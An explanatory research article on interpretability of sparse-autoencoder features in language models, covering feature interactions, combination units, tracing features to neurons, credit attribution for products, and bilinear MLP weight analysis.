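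The residual also usually shrinks with depth. For copying a name in GPT-2 Small, $\text{SAR}_1$ fell from 0.298 at layer 4 to 0.013 at layer 10. At the earliest layers Ma and colleagues tested, the residual was between 0.11 and 0.32. It decreased from early to late layers in eight of nine detailed comparisons; the exception was copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.200 to 0.256. With rotated features, it also decreased in eight of nine. This may be because features at later layers have fewer layers left in which to interact.

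Several parts of a transformer can create interactions, some of them even between unrelated features. For example, many models divide the residual stream by its length before passing it to each layer. Suppose two perpendicular contributions to the stream have lengths 3 and 4. After the division, the first has length 3/3 = 1 if it is alone, but 3/5 = 0.6 if both are present, because their sum has length 5.

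Attention, on the other hand, can multiply particular features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used SAEs to break down the score that decides how much one token attends to another. In a standard attention head, the score is a product of readings from the two tokens. Writing both activations as sums of features turns it into

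$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} z_i^{\text{query}}\, z_j^{\text{key}} \left(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

The query is the token that attends, the key is the token it attends to, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. This is exact for the score, but the amount of attention also depends on the scores of competing tokens.

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends after a second "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The attention heads involved multiply features on the second "Aunt" with features on "Sally", including one for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed that feature from these heads' input at the "Sally" token, the model named generic aunts instead. The SAE decoder simply sums features at each token, so the multiplication happens in the attention heads.

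Interactions can also arise because a later component takes over when another is missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies attention heads in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, where some heads normally supply the answer and others serve as backups. Removing eleven main and backup heads together lowered the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, while the effects of removing each head separately added up to 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the effects were roughly additive. If two SAE features have the same relationship, the response is closer to an OR, where either feature is enough to produce it, and a large residual indicates redundancy rather than a new concept.

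A large steering vector may be enough by itself to produce an effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that adding three features' directions together had an effect in 88.9% of cases, compared with 0% for single features at the same coefficient. But the published angles between the directions imply that the sum is 1.9 times as long as a single direction. Under a stricter comparison, the joint effect was only 1.6 times as large.

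### Telling stored combinations from later ones

The keep-and-remove test also misses combinations that the layer does store. Suppose the later layers are linear and read only the leftover 0.5 from the "Starbucks" example in the first section. Subtracting star or coffee leaves the 0.5 in place as part of $h_0$, so the response is always 0.5 and the test finds no interaction.

Changing the text gives a different answer. If the new text doesn't mention stars, the earlier layers never produce the 0.5, and the response falls to zero. The two experiments therefore come apart:

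| | Joint part stored in the layer | Interaction when removing features | Interaction when changing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later neuron computes ReLU(star + coffee − 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Later layers read the stored part linearly | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

An interaction that appears only when the text changes must already exist at the layer, either in the error or in another feature. It is hard to write four texts that differ only in two features, so only a large difference between the experiments would tell us much. Such a difference would test PolySAE's product terms or Claflin's units better than a joint effect on the output alone.

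### Shapley values and interaction indices

Researchers outside this field have long used game theory to divide credit among a model's inputs. The best-known method is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding an input over all orders in which the inputs could be added. It gives one number per feature, so it can't show an interaction. Suppose the response is 0 with neither star nor coffee, 1 with either alone, and 4 with both. Adding star raises the response by 1 if star comes first and by 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2. Coffee's is also 2. Both values would be the same if the effects were additive, with a response of 2 to either feature alone and 4 to both.

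In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied Shapley values to SAE features in GPT-2 Small. They trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the features and used SHAP, a standard software package, to assign each feature credit for the predictions. They then steered the features in GPT-2 itself to measure their causal effects. The size of a feature's credit correlated only weakly with the size of its causal effect (0.26 to 0.28), and the credit's sign did not predict the effect's direction. Some mismatch is expected because the credits explain the classifier, which may not use the features as GPT-2 does. Different attribution methods also agreed much more with one another than with the steering results.

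*MinShap* (2026), a method for finding redundant inputs, relies more directly on additivity. It assumes that a feature that adds nothing to a small set of features also adds nothing to a larger one, which the paper calls especially natural for SAE features. An AND of coffee and star violates this assumption, because coffee adds nothing alone but adds 1 when star is present.

Interaction indices extend the idea to pairs. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) defines them as weighted averages of the interaction $I$ over all subsets of the other inputs. The Banzhaf index gives every subset the same weight, so it equals the $\bar{I}_{ij}$ of Ma and colleagues. The Shapley index weights subsets differently, and its squares no longer add up to shares of variance.

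The number of model runs needed grows quickly with the number of features. PolySAE keeps 64 features per token, which form 2,016 pairs, so an ordinary pairwise fit would need thousands of runs for a single prompt. Sparse-spectrum methods avoid fitting every pair by assuming that only a few interactions matter. An earlier method of this type handles about 1,000 inputs but needs tens of thousands of runs, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it first fits decision trees to the responses and then reads the interactions from the trees. Thies and colleagues also use trees and report lower errors.

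These methods look well suited to SAE features, but no published work appears to apply them to these features. The closest published application is to attention heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the original ProxySPEX experiments used 5,000 runs for each group of three layers.

### Interactions at individual neurons

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures interactions inside the MLP instead of at the output. A crosscoder is an SAE that rebuilds several layers from one shared set of features. For each neuron and token, the method finds the feature with the largest input to the neuron and treats the inputs from all other features as interactions with it. In the notation of the first section, feature $j$ interacts with the dominant feature at neuron $k$ in proportion to

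$$\lVert w_k \rVert \; \big| z_j\, (r_k \cdot d_j) \big|$$

where $r_k$ holds the neuron's input weights and $w_k$ is the vector it writes.

This measure is quick to compute from the weights and activations, but it is an upper limit on the error from ignoring feature $j$, so it can be large even when there is no interaction. The first section's two neurons, ReLU(star + coffee − 2) and ReLU(star + coffee), receive the same inputs, so the measure is the same for both, although only the first has an interaction. The Shapley–Taylor interaction index gives a more exact measure, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of features. Removing features according to either measure gave similar results.

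In a small model trained on children's stories, the dominant feature supplied on average 30% of a neuron's total input, counting positive and negative inputs alike. Penalising the other inputs while training the crosscoder raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. With the penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each second-layer neuron preserved 63% of what the full crosscoder achieved there, compared with 10% without the penalty. The language model was the same in both cases, so how many features appear to combine at a neuron depends partly on how the crosscoder was trained.

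## From a combination unit to its features, and from features to neurons

The crosscoder study in the previous section measured how features feed into neurons. To trace a combination unit, we work in the opposite direction, first finding the features that set the unit's value and then the neurons that set each feature's value.

No published study appears to have traced a learned non-linear unit through its features to neurons. Claflin changes the units and measures the model's output, but not its neurons. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) traces features to single activation coordinates in image models, but only for ordinary features that are added together. The procedure below therefore combines methods developed for other purposes, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

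### From the unit to its features

In PolySAE, a combination unit is the product $z_i z_j$, so its features are $i$ and $j$. A threshold unit in a stacked SAE is also easy to trace to its features. While the unit is on, its activation is the sum of each feature's activation times that feature's weight, minus a constant set by the threshold.

Claflin's units are harder because each one reads a sum over all active pairs. But the sum can be taken apart exactly. Let $M$ be the first layer of the small network $N$, and let $r$ hold the weights with which a unit reads that layer's output. With $g = M^\top r$, the unit's input is

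$$\text{constant} + \sum_{i<j} z_i z_j \; g \cdot (v_i \odot v_j)$$

where $v_i$ is the embedding of feature $i$, as before. A computer can calculate and rank all of these terms. If a few terms make up most of the total, the unit has identifiable pairs behind it on that token. If the total comes from thousands of small terms, it doesn't, and there is little point in going on to neurons.

For Claflin's unit 4022, the ranking would show whether the product of the emotion and formality features contributes much to the unit at all.

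Ranking pairs is better than ranking single features because removing a feature removes every pair it belongs to. If we remove each feature in turn and add up the drops, we count every pair twice. The same problem occurs with neurons.

### From a feature to its neurons

An SAE's encoder takes a weighted sum of the activation and then applies a threshold. Let $e_f$ be the row of the encoder matrix that belongs to feature $f$, its encoder direction. Before the threshold, the feature's reading is $e_f \cdot x$ plus a constant. Neuron $k$ adds $a_k w_k$ to the residual stream, so it adds

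$$c_{k \to f} = a_k\, (w_k \cdot e_f)$$

to the reading. This is the neuron's direct contribution to the feature.

The formula uses the encoder direction because the encoder determines when the feature fires. The decoder direction can give a different answer. Suppose star has the decoder direction (1, 0, 0) but the encoder direction (1, −0.3, 0), which reduces false readings from coffee. Each unit of activation in a neuron that writes (0, 1, 0) then lowers star's reading by 0.3, even though (0, 1, 0) is perpendicular to star's decoder direction.

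How many terms we have to add up depends on where the SAE sits:

| The SAE reads | Direct contribution of neuron $k$ | Other contributions |
|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | $a_k$ times entry $k$ of $e_f$ | constants |
| MLP output | $a_k\,(w_k \cdot e_f)$ | constants |
| Residual stream | $a_k\,(w_k \cdot e_f)$, for every earlier layer | embedding, attention, constants |

When an SAE is trained on MLP activations, its input is the list of neuron activations, so each feature has one encoder weight and one decoder weight per neuron. The decoder weights show how much of each neuron's activation the feature accounts for.

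*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a paper on erasing knowledge from language models, uses a dictionary in which most of each feature's entries are zero and the rest identify the neurons that jointly define the feature. It then converts the feature into two directions in the residual stream. Multiplying the feature by the layer's output weights gives the vector those neurons write, and this conversion is exact because neurons write by addition. Multiplying it by the input weights gives a direction they read, but this leaves out the non-linearity, so it only roughly describes what makes the neurons fire together.

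Flovik shows that decoder entries can be good enough to edit a model. In an image classifier, each class score is a weighted sum of the final activation's coordinates. Flovik shrank each weight in proportion to the size of the chosen feature's decoder entry for that coordinate. Doing this for a "church" feature cut accuracy on churches to almost zero and hardly affected the other classes. But the edit changes the weights on many coordinates, so it doesn't show which of those coordinates the feature depends on. Steering with the same features also gave similar results.

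**MLP output.** The output is the sum of $a_k w_k$ over the layer's neurons, so the formula applies directly. However, the decoder direction can't be traced back to a unique pattern of neuron activations, because an MLP has more neurons than output dimensions and infinitely many patterns give the same output.

For features of the residual stream, we have to count the neurons of all earlier layers, as well as the embedding and the attention outputs. Attention also brings in vectors from earlier tokens, and neurons helped write those vectors too. To trace these neurons' contributions, we fix the attention weights and the lengths by which normalisation divides the stream at their values from the original run, which makes the path from one MLP to the next linear.

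Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use this method to trace the features of transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding a single activation. They note that the same steps work with neurons in place of features. For a neuron, their formula becomes

$$c_{k \to f} = a_k\; e_f^\top J\, w_k$$

where $J$ is a matrix that adds up every route from the neuron's layer and token to the SAE's, through the stream and the attention heads but not through another MLP. If the stream is the only route, $J$ changes nothing and the formula is the same as before. The contributions of all neurons, embeddings and constants add up exactly to the feature's reading, which is a useful check on the calculation.

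These are only direct contributions. Suppose neuron A adds 1.5 to star, and neuron B, in a later layer, adds 0.5 but fires only because A does. Removing A from the model then lowers star by 2, not 1.5. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* handles such chains by passing credit back through the later neurons.

We should therefore confirm a trace by changing the neurons and running the model again. Ameisen and colleagues ran a similar test on pairs of transcoder features. They scored the connection between each pair, including indirect routes, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the score and the effect of removing the earlier feature. This is good enough for finding candidates, but we can't rely on any single link without testing it.

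### A product has no unique split

Take three neurons that write to the toy SAE from the first section, where star reads the first coordinate and coffee reads the second:

| Neuron | Activation | Output vector | Contribution to star | Contribution to coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | (0.3, 0.2, 0) | 1.5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | | 2 | 3 |

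A combination unit that multiplies star by coffee gives 2 × 3 = 6. How much of the 6 comes from each neuron?

The usual quick method multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the unit's value changes with that activation. The product of star and coffee rises by 3 when star rises by 1, and by 2 when coffee rises by 1. Neuron A therefore gets 1.5 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 6.5, B gets 1.5 and C gets 4. These scores add up to 12, twice the unit's value.

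The doubling is a general property of products, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* derives from Euler's theorem. If multiplying all of a function's inputs by any positive number $c$ multiplies its value by $c^n$, then multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the results gives $n$ times the function's value. For a product of two features, $n$ is 2. For PolySAE's products of three features, the sum would be three times the product's value.

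The simplest fix is to halve everything, which gives A 3.25, B 0.75 and C 2. *RelP* (2025) uses this half rule inside gated MLPs, where the model itself multiplies two readings. Applying the rule to a combination unit extends it slightly, because here the multiplication happens in the decoder that researchers added.

Giving all the credit for a product to one factor also reaches the right total, as halving does. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) study an older kind of network in which one factor of a product acts as a gate and the other carries the signal. They give the signal all the credit because, they reason, a gate controls the flow of information but isn't information itself. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies the same rule to attention, with the attention weight as the gate.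 *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* halves the credit in gated MLPs and gives it all to the signal in attention.

With star and coffee, it is unclear which would be the gate. We could also divide the credit in proportion to the two activations, 2 to 3. Here is what each method gives:

| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 6.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 12 |
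| Half of that | 3.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 6 |
| All credit to star | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 6 |
| All credit to coffee | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| In proportion to the activations | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Removing one neuron at a time | 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 10.5 |

The attributions from four of the methods add up to 6, but these methods differ in which neuron they rank highest, and two of them assign one neuron zero. So a correct total is not evidence that a method has divided the attribution correctly among the neurons.

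Removing neurons seems more objective, but the drops add up to 10.5. Without A, star is 0.5 and coffee is 2, so the product is 1 and the drop is 5. Without B the product is 4.5, and without C it is 2. To see where the extra 4.5 comes from, we can multiply out the two sums:

$$(1.5 + 0.5)(1 + 2) = \underbrace{1.5}_{\text{A alone}} + \underbrace{3}_{\text{A and C}} + \underbrace{0.5}_{\text{A and B}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{B and C}}$$

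Removing either member of a pair removes the whole pair's term, so the 4.5 that belongs to pairs counts twice.

I think this expansion is the best thing to report because it adds up to 6 and needs no rule for dividing credit. It also shows that half of the unit's value needs both A and C, which the single scores leave out. If we need one number per neuron, the half rule has the best justification. It gives each neuron its own term plus half of every pair it belongs to, which is also its Shapley value here. The proportional rule is flawed because it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we double star's activations and halve its decoder direction and its weight in the product, nothing real changes, but star's share of the credit rises from 2/5 to 4/7.

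Even the expansion depends on which value we use to represent an absent neuron. All the figures above use zero. If A fires at 4 on average, we may prefer to replace its activation with that average. Star is then 1.7, coffee is 2.8 and their product is 4.76. The product drops by 1.24 instead of 5, because most of A's contribution is also present on ordinary tokens.

### Neurons that supply the features and neurons that combine them

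The trace so far finds the neurons that produced star and coffee, but it may miss the neuron that combined them. Suppose neuron D fires only when both are present and writes (0, 0, 0.5), the joint part in the "Starbucks" example. Neither star nor coffee depends on the third coordinate, so D's contribution to both is zero, and so is its share of their product. Yet D is the neuron we would want to find when examining the claim that the model itself computes Starbucks from star and coffee.

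The multiplication in the combination unit takes place in the researchers' decoder, not in the model, so tracing the unit's inputs can't tell us where the model does something similar. We need to trace the unit's output as well. In PolySAE, each pair adds $z_i z_j$ times a fixed vector $t_{ij}$ to the reconstruction. We can give each earlier neuron the score

$$s_k = a_k\, (w_k \cdot t_{ij})$$

which is high if the neuron writes in the direction that the pair is supposed to explain. In the toy example, $t_{ij}$ points along the third coordinate. D scores above zero, and A, B and C score zero.

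A high score only makes D a candidate, since a neuron may write in that direction for other reasons. The next step would be to measure D's activation with both features, with each alone and with neither, and to calculate the interaction $I$ from these four values. The features have to be changed before D's layer, for example by editing the text, because D has already fired by the time the activation reaches the SAE. This is a proposal based on the formulas, not an established method. Claflin's units would need an extra approximation, because the rest of the network $N$ is non-linear, which makes the vector that a unit adds vary from token to token.

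### Where the trace breaks

An inactive feature, one below its threshold, has a gradient of zero, so no credit passes through it. Suppose another neuron, E, adds −4 to coffee. Coffee's reading falls from 3 to −1, the feature turns off, and the product falls from 6 to 0. Every neuron now gets zero credit, even E, although removing E would restore the product to 6. Ameisen and colleagues describe a real case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known people and things suppress features for "can't answer". To explain why the model makes up an answer, we have to know why the "can't answer" features are off. They look for such inactive features by comparing prompts where the feature is on with prompts where it is off, and we could do the same for a combination unit.

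**Thresholds.** The direct contributions explain a feature's reading, but a small change in that reading can have a large effect on the unit. Suppose the SAE keeps only the two features with the highest readings, and a third feature, tea, has a reading of 1.8. Removing neuron B lowers star from 2 to 1.5, so the SAE keeps tea instead of star, and the product falls to 0 rather than 4.5. Neurons that contribute to tea but not to star or coffee can affect the unit in the same way.

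If attention brings "coffee" over from the word "espresso" earlier in the sentence, the trace can lead us to neurons on that word. It can't show why the model attended to it, because we held the attention weights fixed. Ameisen and colleagues found that fixing the weights sometimes leaves out the most important step. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their trace of the answer "B" led back to the tokens around option B, but it didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

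**SAE error.** A feature's reading is exactly the sum of its contributions, however bad the reconstruction is, because the encoder takes the original activation as input. Reconstruction error is more of a problem when researchers trace through learned features in several layers, since each layer adds an error vector whose causes the method can't trace. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a disguised request for malicious software, almost everything on the disguised words was error. Tracing directly from the last features to neurons avoids this problem, but it still explains only what the features capture. For example, Claflin's units help predict the error from the features, and tracing one explains the prediction, not the error itself.

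### Features spread over many neurons

The procedure is most useful if a few neurons supply most of a feature's activation. If the star feature is at 2 and the coffee feature is at 3, their product is 6. If both come in equal parts from the same 100 neurons, removing any one neuron lowers the product only to 5.88. No neuron stands out, so the list has no natural cutoff. We would have to remove neurons in groups, and 100 neurons form far too many groups to try them all.

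Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the 2023 SAE paper mentioned in the first section, once thought that SAE features couldn't be where an MLP does its important computation, for reasons he gives in *Some additional SAE thoughts*. An MLP's contribution to a model is its non-linearity, since a linear step can't make new information available to a linear reader. But SAE features in MLPs seem to involve many neurons, so each neuron changes only a little when a feature fires, and any smooth function is almost linear over a small change. By this argument, the important computation must happen somewhere else, and researchers would have to bring individual neurons back into their account of features.

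He withdrew the argument after working through an example with 100 neurons. One feature is a single neuron, with direction (1, 0, 0, ...). The other involves all of them equally, with direction (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, ...). Both directions have length 1. The neurons use GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU. We feed each feature in at some strength and read the same feature from the output:

| Input strength | One neuron | 100 neurons |
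|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.16 | −0.46 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| −10 | 0.00 | −1.59 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 8.41 |

At strengths of −1 and 1, the 100-neuron feature behaves almost linearly, with outputs close to half the input. At −10 and 10, its outputs are exactly ten times those of the single neuron at −1 and 1. The feature can therefore be as non-linear as the single neuron, but it needs an input $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times as strong. Cunningham's original argument implicitly assumed a factor of 100, which would be much less practical.

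A non-linear response depends on two conditions. First, the feature's entries must mostly have the same sign. If half are 0.1 and half are −0.1, the curved parts cancel and the output is exactly half the input at any strength. Second, fewer features can be active at once, because stronger inputs interfere more with one another. In Cunningham's simulations, using more neurons per feature increased the number of nearly perpendicular features that could fit, but fewer of them could be active together before the non-linear response disappeared.

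A long list of neurons may describe a real computation, so a diffuse trace isn't enough reason to dismiss a feature. The contributions may also come from many layers. Cunningham trained a small network of MLP layers to map pairs of inputs to outputs and looked for a single layer that determined each answer. He found none, because the answers improved gradually from layer to layer and became correct only near the end. He doesn't consider this decisive for real language models, but if they work similarly, neurons throughout the model could each contribute a little to a feature in the residual stream.

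Evidence from real models is mixed. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) compared a sample of features from a million-feature SAE with every neuron in all earlier layers of Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the neuron whose activation correlated best with a feature's was almost unrelated to it in meaning. Most of these features are therefore unlikely to be copies of single neurons, but a feature could still come from three or four neurons, none of which resembles it alone.

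Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found much closer matches between features and neurons than *Scaling Monosemanticity* did. They compared the features of 13 transcoders with single neurons, counting a match only when the feature's read and write directions were both close to the neuron's. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, matching features accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. Few features matched in early layers. A transcoder is trained to imitate one MLP, while a residual-stream SAE is trained on the combined output of many layers, which may explain much of the difference between the two papers' results. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a similar pattern in SAEs trained on MLP output but did not study those SAEs in detail.

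The trace is short for a feature that matches one neuron, but it isn't clear that the other features correspond to anything in the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how the transcoder's output responds to small changes in its input and compared this with the MLP's response. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron-like features alone scored equally well, while the rest scored only about 0.05.

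Many of the other features also seem to depend on chance. In one type of transcoder, they stayed fairly close to their random starting directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the features at neuron directions instead, the share of features whose reading direction was at least moderately similar to a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. The dictionary's initialisation can therefore affect whether a trace ends in one neuron or in hundreds. Before tracing a combination unit, it would make sense to retrain the dictionary from a different starting point and check that its features reappear.

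Some features appear to combine a few neurons usefully. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer fire, and each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder has features that mix two to four neurons and respond to red much more selectively. A trace would work well here because the list is short and the neurons make sense together. For features that draw on dozens or hundreds of neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski say they have no way to understand the combination.

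## Reading feature pairs from the model's own weights

The previous section traced features to the neurons that write them but didn't cover what those neurons read. If a neuron fires because it multiplies a reading of the star feature by a reading of the coffee feature, its input weights should show this, without any need to train combination units. The weights give an exact answer for every pair of features in one kind of MLP, but researchers have to approximate it for the MLPs in most current language models.

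### Products in a bilinear MLP

In a bilinear MLP, each neuron takes two linear readings of its input and multiplies them:

$$a_k = (r_k \cdot x)(s_k \cdot x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_k a_k\, w_k$$

This is a gated MLP without the non-linear function that normally acts on one of the readings. The bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and colleagues also multiply readings, but they do so in the researchers' dictionary rather than in the model itself.

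Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, showed that such a layer handles features strictly in pairs. Suppose the input is a sum of features, $x = \sum_i z_i d_i$, and we want to know how strongly the layer writes in a direction $u$, such as the encoder direction of a later feature. Multiplying out gives

$$u \cdot \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, B_{ij}, \qquad B_{ij} = \sum_k (w_k \cdot u)(r_k \cdot d_i)(s_k \cdot d_j)$$

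Each term of $B_{ij}$ is one neuron's output weight, times its first reading of feature $i$, times its second reading of feature $j$. The sum over $i$ and $j$ includes each pair of different features in both orders, so the full strength of a pair is $B_{ij} + B_{ji}$. We can calculate this strength from the weights and the dictionary without running the model on any text.

The strength also gives the interaction from the first section:

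$$I = z_i z_j\,(B_{ij} + B_{ji})$$

This holds whatever other features are active, because every other term involves at most one of the two features and cancels. A single bilinear layer has no interactions among three or more features, so the pairwise model of Ma and colleagues would fit the layer's output perfectly.

The formula is exact only if we account for all of $x$. Besides the features, a real input contains the SAE's constant vector and its reconstruction error, and the layer multiplies both by every feature. We can treat them as two extra features, but the product of the coffee feature and the error vector is hard to interpret. We also have to hold normalisation fixed, as in the previous section.

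### Two neurons that compute one product

Take star and coffee from the toy example, with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let $u$ be the third coordinate. Neuron P reads star and star + coffee, and has an output weight of 0.5. Neuron Q reads star and star − coffee, and has an output weight of −0.5. If star is 2 and coffee is 1, P's activation is 2 × 3 = 6 and Q's is 2 × 1 = 2. Their contributions to the output are:

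| Neuron | Star × star | Star × coffee | Coffee × coffee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Q | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Together the neurons compute star × coffee, although neither does so alone. Q supplies half of the interaction and also cancels P's response to star alone. Without Q, a star with no coffee would give an output of 2. Yet the direct contributions from the previous section, which are the totals in the last column, make Q appear to work against the feature.

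We can add the neurons' shares of each pair, so we don't need a rule for dividing credit between P and Q. The earlier problem of splitting a product arises only when we ask which neurons in previous layers supplied star and coffee.

### A negation circuit in a small language model

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) applied the formula to a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They trained ordinary SAEs on the inputs and outputs of its MLPs. Each dictionary had 2,048 features, so each output feature has about 2.1 million possible pairs of input features.

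One output feature fires on words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Its strongest pairs combine a negation feature with a feature that makes negative words more likely. Either feature alone has almost no effect on the output feature, so it behaves like an AND. This example was hand-picked, but it is the clearest published case of researchers reading a joint computation between SAE features directly from a language model's weights.

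Pearce and colleagues studied the sum over neurons and did not break the circuit down by neuron. The formula would give that breakdown, so this model would be a good place to finish tracing a pair of features to the neurons that combine them.

They also found a shorter description of each output feature. For a fixed direction $u$, we can rewrite the layer's output as a weighted sum of squares:

$$u \cdot \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_m \lambda_m\, (v_m \cdot x)^2$$

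The directions $v_m$, called eigenvectors, are perpendicular to one another. As in the rank-two PolySAE example, a pure product of two perpendicular features needs two eigenvectors, with weights $\lambda$ of equal size and opposite sign. The negation feature comes close to this pattern, with two dominant weights of 0.62 and −0.66. But the two squares together correlate at only 0.66 with the feature's actual activation (0.76 on tokens where it is active), so the other terms in the sum also matter.

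Pearce and colleagues tested whether eigenvectors recover a computation known in advance by training a bilinear image classifier on an artificial task. The correct label was "true" if an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. The classifier's weights produced one large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector measured exactly this similarity.

Results for language-model features are encouraging but depend on the dictionary. In the children's-story model and two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters, approximations using only two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with most features on tokens where those features were active. For one set of SAEs, training 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, but lowered reconstruction error, the usual measure of a dictionary's quality, only from 0.17 to 0.15. Two dictionaries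 with similar reconstruction error can therefore give very different impressions of how simple the model's computations are.

### What ordinary MLPs add

Few language models use bilinear MLPs, although they seem to perform only slightly worse. With the same amount of data, Pearce and colleagues' bilinear model reached a prediction loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, the gated MLP common in current models. With the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) also describes bilinear transformers as comparable to standard ones, while *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that they sometimes perform worse and proposes a different gate to close the gap.

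In a SwiGLU layer, the first reading passes through the Swish function, $t \cdot \text{sigmoid}(t)$. Each neuron then computes

$$a_k = \text{sigmoid}(r_k \cdot x)\,(r_k \cdot x)(s_k \cdot x)$$

This is the bilinear neuron multiplied by the sigmoid of the first reading, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on every feature contributing to that reading. Suppose the first reading is 2, all from star, and the second is 1, all from coffee. Their product is 2, and the sigmoid, 0.88, reduces it to 1.76. If a third feature, tea, lowers the first reading by 3, the sigmoid falls to 0.27 and the star–coffee term to 0.54. In a bilinear neuron the term would stay at 2. We can still list the pairs on a given token by holding the sigmoid fixed, but the list may change on the next token.

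A ReLU neuron doesn't have a fixed interaction strength for a pair either. The neuron ReLU(star + coffee − 2) from the first section has an interaction of 1, but the interaction disappears if a third feature adds 2 to the neuron's input. Sharkey explains the difference by treating a neuron as a linear function of the input multiplied by a modifier. In a bilinear neuron, the modifier is another linear function of the input. In a ReLU neuron, it is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and we have to run the neuron we are trying to explain to find out which.

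One response is to convert an existing model. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama-1.1B, a gated model, and gradually turned its Swish function into a straight line during further training. After 400 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy trained the same way that kept Swish. The pair formula is exact for the converted model, but retraining may have changed the neurons' roles, so the pairs may differ from the original model's.

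We could also leave the model alone and approximate its MLPs. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the best quadratic approximation to an MLP whose inputs follow a bell curve. For a single ReLU with a standard bell-curve input, this is

$$\text{ReLU}(t) \approx 0.20 + 0.50\,t + 0.20\,t^2$$

The squared term contains products of features, so it again gives every pair a strength. The approximation misses only about 3% of the variance, but it is inaccurate on unusual inputs. At $t = -5$, for example, it gives 2.7 instead of 0. This could be a serious problem for SAE features, which are usually inactive and sometimes very strong.

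In a small ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits, the quadratic version explained more than 95% of the variance in the output. Belrose and Rigg did not test language models, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

### Taking the derivative at one input

A simpler approximation is MLP linearization, which replaces the MLP with a straight line near one chosen input $x_0$. The first step is to calculate the gradient of a later feature's reading, which shows how fast the reading changes in each direction. For an SAE on the output of an ordinary MLP, the gradient is

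$$g_f = \sum_k (w_k \cdot e_f)\; \sigma'(r_k \cdot x_0 + b_k)\; r_k$$

where $e_f$ is the later feature's encoder direction and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the neuron's non-linear function. An earlier feature gets the score $z_i\,(g_f \cdot d_i)$. Each neuron's share of this score is again one term in a sum.

A single gradient gives a linear approximation, which has no interactions, so it can't reveal an AND. If the later feature computes star × coffee, then star and coffee each get a score of 2 when star is 2 and coffee is 1. Two features whose effects add could get the same scores. We have to take the gradient at several inputs to tell these cases apart. For the product, the slope for star rises from 0 to 1 as coffee goes from 0 to 1.

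Researchers have tried linearization on five SAE features in two small transformers, one with one layer and one with two. They compared each feature's gradient with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to predict which tokens would activate the feature. Most of one feature's top examples contained an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, so the feature seemed to respond only to that. Its gradient also predicted a response to an unrelated Hindi letter, and a test prompt confirmed that the letter activated the feature, though less strongly.

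The method also worked well for a feature that fires on "is" in texts about religion or politics. The gradient showed that the feature detects the word directly from the token's embedding and gets the context from one attention head, which responds to words like "soul" and "mythology".

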